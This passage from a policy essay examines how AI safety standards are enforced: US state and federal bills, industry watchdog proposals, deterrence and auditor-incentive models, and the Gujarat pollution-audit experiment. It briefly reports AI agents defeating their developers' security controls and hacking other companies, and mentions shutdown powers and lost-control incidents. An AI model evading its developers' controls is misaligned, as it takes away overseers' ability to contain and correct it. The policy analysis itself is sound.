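American legislators have mostly borrowed the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published for voluntary use in January 2023. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where a system could cause harm, tests for those harms and decides which to deal with first. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so the framework has no common pass mark.

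The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few intentional abuses, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide. To use one of the act's defences against liability, a company must both discover its own violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and presumed that they had done so if they met the act's specific duties. For a company using such a system, these duties included a risk management programme that took account of NIST's framework or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower law in 2026, before its duties took effect, so there is no evidence of whether the presumption would have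 improved companies' risk management or only their paperwork.

An older Ohio law makes a similar bargain over cybersecurity. Since 2018, a company sued over a data breach has been able to defend itself by proving that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST. This gives companies a reason to adopt good practices without an inspectorate to force them. But courts may struggle to tell real programmes from imitations, as Krawiec argued of corporate compliance programmes. NIST's AI framework makes this harder because it contains so few measurable requirements.

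Courts can also give a voluntary standard force without a special statute. Someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and American courts accept industry standards as evidence of what that involves. A person harmed by an AI system could argue that the developer was negligent because it ignored NIST's advice on testing. The developer could also use the same document in its defence.

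Courts do not have to accept an industry's view of what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that followed a weak standard could lose a negligence case in the same way, unless a strong safe harbour protected it. How much a safe harbour encourages gaming therefore depends on whether a judge can still consider if the standard was good enough.

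### Standards set by government

California may go beyond rewarding companies that follow a standard. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The agency also recommended letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

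These recommendations resulted from California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September 2026 after reports that AI agents had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies. The order gave the agency until 16 November to advise on changing state law. The options it listed included placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases of lost control. SB 53's definition leaves out many such cases when nobody is hurt.

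Under another option in the order, verification organisations would check companies' safety frameworks against standards that the organisations themselves judged adequate. Under the November recommendations, the state would set the baseline. If verifiers decide which standard is adequate and developers choose their verifier, a developer can game the system by choosing a verifier that accepts an easy standard and audits leniently. A state baseline would fix the minimum standard, but developers could still look for a lenient verifier if the law let them choose.

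A state baseline would also close the easiest loophole in SB 53, since a developer could not rewrite the state's text a week before a launch. A shutdown order could cost a leading developer far more than a $1 million fine, but it would work best against models that run on the developer's own computers. Once a company has published a model's weights, the state can order it to stop offering the model, but other people will still have copies.

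The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Meanwhile, the State of California order speeds up implementation of the auditor laws Newsom had just signed. It moves the deadline for the verification organisations' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and work on the auditor register from January 2029 to December 2027.

US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create enforceable safety and security standards for the most advanced AI, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that the bill would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before releasing them to the public. Schatz told Grube that companies building the technology should not be regulating themselves.

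Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection blocks such a request, so its failure doesn't show how a full vote would have gone.

Warner had introduced a different bill in July. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release. Those that didn't would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, or at least $36.5 million over a year. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the government could not block the release or make the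 developer fix what the tests found. The NSA would only share guidance to inform the company's voluntary actions, so a developer could comply fully and still release a model after receiving a worrying report.

### An industry-funded watchdog

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body that industry pays for and government supervises. On 14 July 2026 he proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and reviews its disciplinary decisions.

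Demis Hassabis called for a standards body whose testing of AI models would be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026). Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wanted the body running before the end of the year. SiliconANGLE reported that independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board, and that private companies would supply most of the computing infrastructure and technical talent.

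Mark Thomas had already proposed a FINRA for AI in Lawfare in April, and Google adopted the structure in its own policy framework in June. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). That version would put the new body under the SEC. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with a clear statutory mandate to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them. SEC oversight would be legally convenient, but the agency's expertise is in securities. If it could not evaluate a test for biological weapons risks, it would struggle to tell whether the new body had chosen a good one.

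The comparison with FINRA also leaves out the voluntary first stage. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so expulsion can end a business. A developer that volunteered its models for testing could stop when the results became embarrassing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from the agency's first day. The two men agree that an outside body should test frontier models, but disagree about whether the government should have the final decision.

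### Why Australia stopped short

Australia prepared to make a voluntary standard mandatory and then decided against it. In September 2024 its industry department published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a list of ten "guardrails" that included risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. At the same time it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, nine of which were almost the same as the voluntary ones. The tenth required organisations to demonstrate compliance through a conformity assessment, and it took the place of a voluntary guardrail on engaging with the people their systems affect. The proposal would therefore have added a formal check as well as legal force.

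In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until a review had identified gaps in existing law. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that poorly designed regulation could hold this back. The government's National AI Plan, published that December, left out standalone guardrails. The government reasoned that Australia's laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and other subjects already applied to AI, that existing regulators knew their own sectors, and that new rules should respond to demonstrated gaps. It announced an AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding, to help find those gaps. New official guidance had already replaced the voluntary standard in October 2025, condensing its ten guardrails into six practices.

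The government's reasons are fairly persuasive for recruitment software, since discrimination law already applies to employers who use it, but less persuasive for frontier models. Consumer law can compensate people after a product harms them, but it does not require developers to check, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone make a weapon. Because no penalty or legal protection depended on the voluntary standard, Australian companies had little reason to game it and faced no legal consequences for ignoring it.

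### Does delegation hand the rules to industry?

Critics of outside standards suspect that companies will still write the rules, in standards committees instead of on their own websites. Committee work takes years and is mostly unpaid, so large companies can afford to send experts and small campaign groups usually cannot. The finished standards can also be hard to get, because standards bodies sell them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that the public must have free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

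OpenAI's position shows how a company could support binding law and keep control of its content. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that in September 2026 the company described lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements while working with other laboratories on "industry-led standards". These aims are compatible if companies contribute expertise and government makes the decisions. But if Congress required developers to follow standards the industry had agreed, the developers would have written the substance of the law. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory standards, and for audits to be mandatory and independent.

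Defenders of delegation reply that governments lack the necessary expertise, and that a good system leaves the final decision to public authorities. The European Commission requests each harmonised standard and can refuse to give it legal effect. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to one. If the standards bodies fail to produce a standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity. The SEC has comparable power over FINRA's rules.

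These powers are useful only if officials know enough to use them. An agency with its own engineers could read a draft test for cyberattack skills, notice that the questions were too easy, and send it back. Without engineers, it would have to rely on the companies' judgment of their own test. Hassabis's plan has this weakness because the body would depend on the private sector for both hardware and talent, even if its board were independent. A government that writes the standard itself can have the same problem. If California writes its baseline standards with few technical staff, it will probably borrow heavily from what developers already do.

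A company that writes its own plan can word it as vaguely as it likes. If the law instead applies a standard written by a committee, the company has to persuade competitors, some of whom may already do better and want their rivals to bear the same costs. This advantage of delegation depends on the companies wanting different things, and they might all prefer a standard without numerical limits.

### Stale rules and protected incumbents

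The other common objection to binding outside standards is that they will be out of date by the time they take effect. Europe's experience supports this objection, since the European Commission requested its standards in 2023 and the duties they support will not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest. A list of dangerous-capability tests written in 2023 would be of little use now, because newer models can act in ways those tests were not designed to measure.

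Supporters answer that the law can set the duty and leave the details to a document that is easier to change. The AI Act's duty to use state-of-the-art evaluation need not change when the best tests do. The code, which is separate from the legislation, provides for a review at least every two years, which is quicker than amending an act but still slow for frontier AI. Hassabis suggested that updates from his standards body could become more frequent over time, SiliconANGLE reported. But each revision gives companies another chance to lobby for a weaker text, and auditors need a stable version to audit against.

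Binding standards may also favour established companies. An annual audit costing $2 million would take 0.01 per cent of revenue from a developer earning $20 billion and 4 per cent from one earning $50 million. Established companies can also press for standards that match their existing practices, which a new competitor would have to develop from nothing. Suspicion is therefore reasonable when the heads of the leading laboratories ask for regulation.

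The industry leaders whom Axios compared all wanted to regulate only the small class of frontier models that could create catastrophic or strategic risks, so most start-ups would face no new duties. A small company that builds one of those models is a harder case. California's revenue threshold could exempt it from writing a framework, which protects competition but leaves a dangerous model without a safety plan. Warner's July bill would cover that company from the start because, as King & Spalding note, it defines frontier models by their capabilities. A legislature could subsidise the company's audit or give it free access to government testing, which would reduce the burden without lowering the standard for the model.

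## Theory: when pretending to comply pays

California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Whether these fines change a company's behaviour also depends on how much it gains by cheating and how likely anyone is to notice. Economic models show how these factors combine, and why an auditor or an industry club might settle for the appearance of safety.

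### The arithmetic of cheating

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's model of deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected benefit than any other use of the same time and resources. Offenders need no unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. Becker had tax evasion and white-collar crime in mind as well as burglary, so the model also suits a company deciding whether to fake a safety test. If the company cares only about expected profit, it cheats when

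G > p × F

where G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, and F is the penalty.

A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion would gain $50 million by skipping a test and launching early. A $1 million penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain, because it would still gain $49 million. A penalty of 3 per cent of turnover, or $900 million, would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded about 5.6 per cent ($50 million divided by $900 million).

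The chance of detection depends on how likely an inspector is to come and how likely the inspector is to see through the faked evidence. The table shows four combinations, all with the $900 million penalty.

| Developers inspected | Inspections that expose the fake | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 4 | 5% | $45 million | Yes |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 10% | $90 million | No |
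| 2 in 5 | 1 in 4 | 10% | $90 million | No |
| All | 1 in 20 | 5% | $45 million | Yes |

Deterrence depends on the product of the penalty, the inspection rate and the quality of evidence, so a very low value for one can cancel out high values for the others. Inspecting every developer does not deter faking here if inspectors only read the paperwork and miss 19 fakes in 20.

Raising the fine alone may not deter a company from skipping the test, though legislators may be tempted to rely on it because raising a fine costs almost nothing and inspectors need salaries. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, a fine of just over $1 billion would make skipping the test unprofitable. But the company will consider the fine it expects to pay, and courts and regulators may be reluctant to impose the maximum. Becker also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that a higher chance of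 conviction deters more than a harsher punishment, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar formula to India's data protection law. In its example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a company that doesn't comply risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a further 1 billion in lost reputation. With a 15 per cent chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Even at 3 per cent, the expected loss would exceed that cost. The paper concludes that the fines are already large and that compliance depends mainly on the regulator's capacity to detect breaches.

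Both calculations treat the chance of detection as fixed, but a company can spend money to lower it. In the second row of the table, cheating does not pay because half of inspections expose the fake. If more convincing paperwork reduced that to a quarter, the developer's expected penalty would fall from $90 million to $45 million, and cheating would pay as long as the extra paperwork cost less than $5 million. A legal argument that no breach occurred could have the same effect. Larger fines make both tactics more valuable, so a regulator that raises fines without improving its inspections may get less open defiance and more gaming.

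### What the fine leaves out

Besides fining a company, a regulator or court may order it to withdraw a model. If one model brought in half of the illustrative developer's revenue, a month off the market would cost $1.25 billion in sales, more than the $900 million fine, although the lost profit would be smaller. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can also remove the gain from cheating, because a developer that cannot launch until it has completed the test saves no time by skipping it.

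Personal liability matters because managers make a company's decisions. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may skip a test even when the company stands to lose. A personal fine or a ban from senior jobs would affect that manager directly, while a penalty paid by the company may not.

A company has less reason to fear a penalty if it would go bankrupt before paying it in full. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". A start-up that will fail unless it launches first may also care little about a fine that would arrive two years later.

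### Effort follows what gets measured

A regulator can only reward or penalise what it can observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests.

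In the central version of the model, a worker's costs depend on the total attention spent on all tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention from the rest. Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 hours. It can spend them improving its AI model's results on a fixed set of questions, which the regulator scores, or searching for unlisted dangers, which the regulator cannot score. If an hour on the questions cuts the expected fine by $10,000 and an hour of searching doesn't cut it at all, a team that cares only about the fine will spend all 100 hours on the questions, even if the fine is doubled.

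Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. This advice is hard to apply to AI developers because the market already rewards them for speed. If a regulator stopped penalising bad test results, the safety team might spend its hours finishing the product instead of searching for unlisted dangers.

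Their other remedies are easier to apply to AI safety. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first kind of work do not draw effort away from the second. A regulator could likewise leave the fixed tests to the developer and have an outside team look for unlisted dangers. An employer can also weaken the rewards for competing activities. For example, a developer could stop paying safety staff a bonus for launching on time.

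Goodhart's law describes the problem more broadly. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". As long as developers train for caution in general, models that refuse most dangerous questions on a test may also tend to refuse dangerous requests from the public. Once a law requires a certain score, developers have a reason to train on the test questions instead, and that relationship weakens. Shifting effort is one cause of this breakdown, and outright cheating, as in South Carolina, is another.

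*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that providers can game rules on a model's accuracy for its worst-served group by randomising between models. Suppose a rule demands 60 per cent accuracy for both men and women. One model scores 90 per cent for men and 50 for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random would score 70 per cent for both groups and pass, without having built a compliant model. A regulator can use the paper's mathematics to check in advance whether a proposed measure has this weakness, assuming providers are rational and maximise their expected gains.

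### Why careless companies join clubs

Under a voluntary standard, companies also decide whether to take part. For example, an industry club's safety badge might bring any member $10 million in extra sales. Following the club's rules might cost a careful developer $2 million, because it already does most of what they require, and a careless one $30 million. If the club reliably expels members that break the rules, only the careful developer would gain by joining.

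If nobody checks, the careless developer can join, ignore the rules and keep the full $10 million, while the careful one keeps $8 million. Customers may eventually notice that having the badge doesn't show that a developer follows the rules. If the badge's value falls below $2 million, the careful developer has no commercial reason to keep following them. Economists call this adverse selection, because the club attracts the least desirable members.

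Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, named adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as challenges for industry self-regulation. Moral hazard here means that a company relaxes its efforts after joining a scheme because membership protects it. A free rider stays outside the scheme and benefits from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it.

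Much of this research concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry started in 1989 because of its poor public image. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examined it as a case of firms policing themselves without penalties. Such clubs can become stronger, however. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes later research in which members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that were reducing toxic chemicals. It also reports that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. A club can therefore attract firms whether or not it improves safety, because they benefit from calming the public.

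### Auditors whom clients choose and pay

Honest outside auditors could solve the club's problem, but a company that hires its own auditor can switch to another. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to default, are in a similar position because the firms issuing the bonds pay them. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modelled this market in *The Credit Ratings Game*, after many top-rated investments collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

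In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for its publication, so an agency that reports bad news may earn nothing. An agency that inflates a rating earns its fee now but loses reputation if the investment later defaults. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while trusting investors believe them.

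Credit rating agencies inflate ratings more when there are many trusting investors, when defaults are rare, and when the client is especially valuable. Competition can make things worse, because an issuer with two agencies can choose to publish only the more flattering rating. Under a wide range of assumptions, the market works better with one agency than with two.

This is discouraging for AI auditing, where a few developers would provide most of the work and each client would be very valuable. If a model caused a catastrophe only once in many years, a lenient auditor would also keep its reputation for a long time. Opening the market to more auditors might bring in new expertise, but it would also give developers more chances to shop around for a lenient one.

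Bolton and colleagues considered making issuers pay for a rating before they see it. In their model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but does not stop issuers from shopping for them, so Bolton and colleagues would also require publication of every rating an issuer commissions. The Illinois rule that an audit fee cannot depend on the result resembles upfront payment, but the state does not require developers to publish opinions they sought and then dropped. An agency that is paid whatever rating it gives may also put less work into accuracy, so somebody has to oversee its methods.

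An auditor can be lenient without being knowingly dishonest. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowing it. In experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party skewed people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

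Becker's formula is of little use for auditors like these, because an auditor who sincerely accepts the client's view of an ambiguous test result doesn't expect to be punished for lying. Changing who hires the auditor may therefore do more than raising the penalty for a false report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested such a change on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

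*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and limits on the other services an auditor can sell to its clients. These measures reduce an auditor's dependence on a client but don't end it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that most current proposals for private verification create this conflict by design. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

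### Racing, and promising not to

A developer's gain from cheating also depends on what its rivals do. Evolutionary game theorists study this with simulated populations in which companies copy whichever strategies earn the most. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing for a large prize. Each can pay for safety precautions, or skip them and move faster at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

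Suppose skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast. Two unsafe companies then earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time as two safe ones if they avoid disaster, and nothing if they don't. If the risk of disaster is below one third, both do better on average by being unsafe. If it is above about 78 per cent, companies tend to choose safety by themselves. Between those levels, both would do better if both were safe, but each is tempted to speed up because a lone unsafe company almost always wins the race.

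In this model, punishing every unsafe company also suppresses risk-taking where it is worthwhile, and the regulator may not know how large the risk is. Han and colleagues instead let companies promise each other to be safe, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. If a company breaks the promise, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A rival that does this loses some of its own speed. Companies that never promise are not punished.

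When the risk was low, most simulated companies declined to promise safety and took risks openly. In much of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy was to promise safety, keep the promise and punish rivals that broke theirs. Companies using this strategy raced unsafely against any that refused to promise, so refusing brought no advantage over them. But when punishment took too little from the cheater compared with what the punisher lost, some companies promised safety and cheated. The model therefore supports voluntary commitments with penalties for breaking them, not voluntary commitments alone.

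Some of its assumptions favor this approach. It assumes that everyone can tell whether a company took precautions and that a promise to be safe has one clear meaning, which a vaguely worded framework under California's SB 53 does not have.

The model also includes only the companies' own gains and losses, which is why a disaster risk of almost one in three can appear worth taking. If a disaster would kill members of the public, the acceptable risk would be far lower, and two companies might agree to run a risk that everyone else would reject.

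### Paying private regulators to look

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the race. In its model, the government sets safety targets and requires every company to hire a licensed regulator to check that it meets them. A regulator can spend money on good tools and staff, in which case it catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies in the main example. If it saves the money, it catches none. Companies see which choice their regulator has made before they decide how safe to be.

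In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails. Investing in good tools costs a regulator 1 unit, and the bounty is worth 1.2. But once the regulator invests, companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit. A regulator that doesn't invest avoids that loss, but the companies it oversees go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues preferred what they call vigilant incentives, where the government pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A regulator that invests deters its companies, keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 ahead, while one that doesn't invest lets unsafe companies through and loses the payment. Many simulated regulators invested under this scheme, but some didn't because they became complacent after a quiet period.

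The scheme depends on the government finding the failures that the private regulator missed. If it can't, the government would pay good and bad regulators alike and give neither a reason to invest. This is a worry for governments that are considering private regulators because they lack their own experts. Bova and colleagues say that private regulators cannot replace government monitoring. They left out regulatory capture, in which a company wins over its regulator, and acknowledge that the prize for being first could outweigh anything the government pays.

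The 60 per cent detection rate was roughly the best rate in the model, not an estimate of what real AI auditors achieve. A higher rate deterred companies from taking risks that were worthwhile under the model's assumptions. This mattered less when the model included large harms to the public, which made higher detection rates easier to justify. A government regulator with the same detection rate stopped all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma range, but it also punished many low-risk companies. Bova and colleagues preferred private regulators partly for this reason, so a reader who worries more about catastrophe than about delay could draw the opposite conclusion from the same results.

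They also rejected voluntary agreements as a replacement for government targets where the public bears part of the risk, because companies making an agreement have no reason to count harm to outsiders. Private regulators could still enforce promises that go beyond the government's minimum.

Real people do not always follow the incentives in such models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-person race. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe move also increased the player's private risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

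The researchers had predicted that a maximum of 90 per cent would produce safer play than 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Participants were more likely to play unsafe when they were falling behind or after their opponent had played unsafe. These patterns come from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and company boards may calculate more carefully than participants in an experiment. Still, the results suggest that a larger penalty may have little effect on a company that thinks it is losing, and that visible cheating by one developer could spread to others.

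### Could reputation or liability do the job?

In some models, companies might hold back even without a regulator. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, and both know that going too far beyond what safety research can handle risks disaster. When the firms are level, both pause if their capabilities are not too far above this safety threshold, and race if they are well above it. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), such restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities. Independent checks could therefore be useful even where companies want to slow down.

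Customers can also pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to other businesses. Those businesses bear some of the costs when the model fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among them generally increases the developer's investment in safety. A bank, for example, has good reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data, but much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, because the bank would bear almost none of that harm.

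Reputation also works only if customers find out what a developer does. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) treats journalists who investigate developers as "soft" regulation, and builds on earlier work in which safe development required users to adjust their trust to how effective regulators were. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and can monitor its outputs, but unsafe strategies can still persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak. In these models, reputation seems to complement regulation more than replace it.

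The case for replacing detailed rules with liability is stronger. If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would gain nothing from passing a meaningless test, and it could use its own knowledge to find the cheapest way to prevent that harm. This is a good argument for common, moderate harms with an identifiable cause.

It is much weaker for catastrophes. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million to remove the risk, even though this would spare the public $1 billion in expected harm. Victims might also be unable to prove which model contributed to an attack. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers insolvency alongside other possible distortions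 in the frontier AI industry, including a race for market share and developers being too big to fail.

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers that developers choose. An insurer that overlooked a danger could lose its own capital, whereas a lenient auditor might lose only some future business. The insurer could also charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But its losses stop at the policy limit, so an insurer with a $10 billion limit would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $10 billion or $1 trillion.

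## Field experiments on inspectors and auditors

Economic models can explain why a company would hire a lenient auditor or ignore a weak inspector, but they can't establish how often companies do so. Two experiments in India and one in California measured the effects of changing auditors' incentives or sending inspectors to workplaces chosen by lottery.

### What random assignment rules out

Factories with recent safety inspections may have more injuries than factories without them even if the inspectors did no harm, because most inspections follow violations or complaints, as Scientific American's *Job Killer?* points out. Comparing each factory before and after its inspection can create the opposite error, because a factory that attracts an inspector after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever the inspector does. Voluntary audits can also look more effective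 than they are, because careful companies may be the first to volunteer.

Choosing which factories to inspect by lottery rules out these explanations, because the inspected and uninspected factories then start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, such as how much the managers care about safety. If a gap too large to be luck later opens between the two groups, the inspections caused it. But a lottery can't separate the effects of several changes made at once, which matters a great deal for the first of these experiments.

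### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required third-party pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court ordered them because government inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

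The formal safeguards looked strong. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues concluded that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

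In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 control plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers picked the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

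Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The colleges found about 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, but the ordinary auditors had reported about 84 per cent. The auditors had falsely reported compliance for about 29 per cent of readings.

The pattern of false readings suggests that auditors made up numbers rather than just measuring carelessly. For airborne particles, ordinary auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The rechecks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a sample.

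The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent. But auditors in the reformed group still reported 39 per cent of particle readings in the suspicious band, while rechecks found only 14 per cent there.

Some audit firms worked for both groups at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it audited a plant in the reformed group, where someone other than the plant appointed the firm, paid it and checked its work. The difference therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

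### Did the plants get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, where a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit of 30.

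But the share of readings within the limits was only about 3 percentage points higher in the reformed group than in the control group, where it was 57 per cent, and chance could explain the difference. Most of the improvement came from very dirty plants that polluted less but still broke the law.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent when they found more than 10 times the limit. An honest audit was therefore much riskier for the worst polluters than for a plant slightly over the limit. About a tenth of the plants that filed audits had lost their electricity or water at least once in the year before the experiment, so plants had reason to take the threat seriously.

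How much pollution fell is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on several control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. Roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year. This complicates the comparison of audit reports, but the pollution survey covered plants whether or not they had filed.

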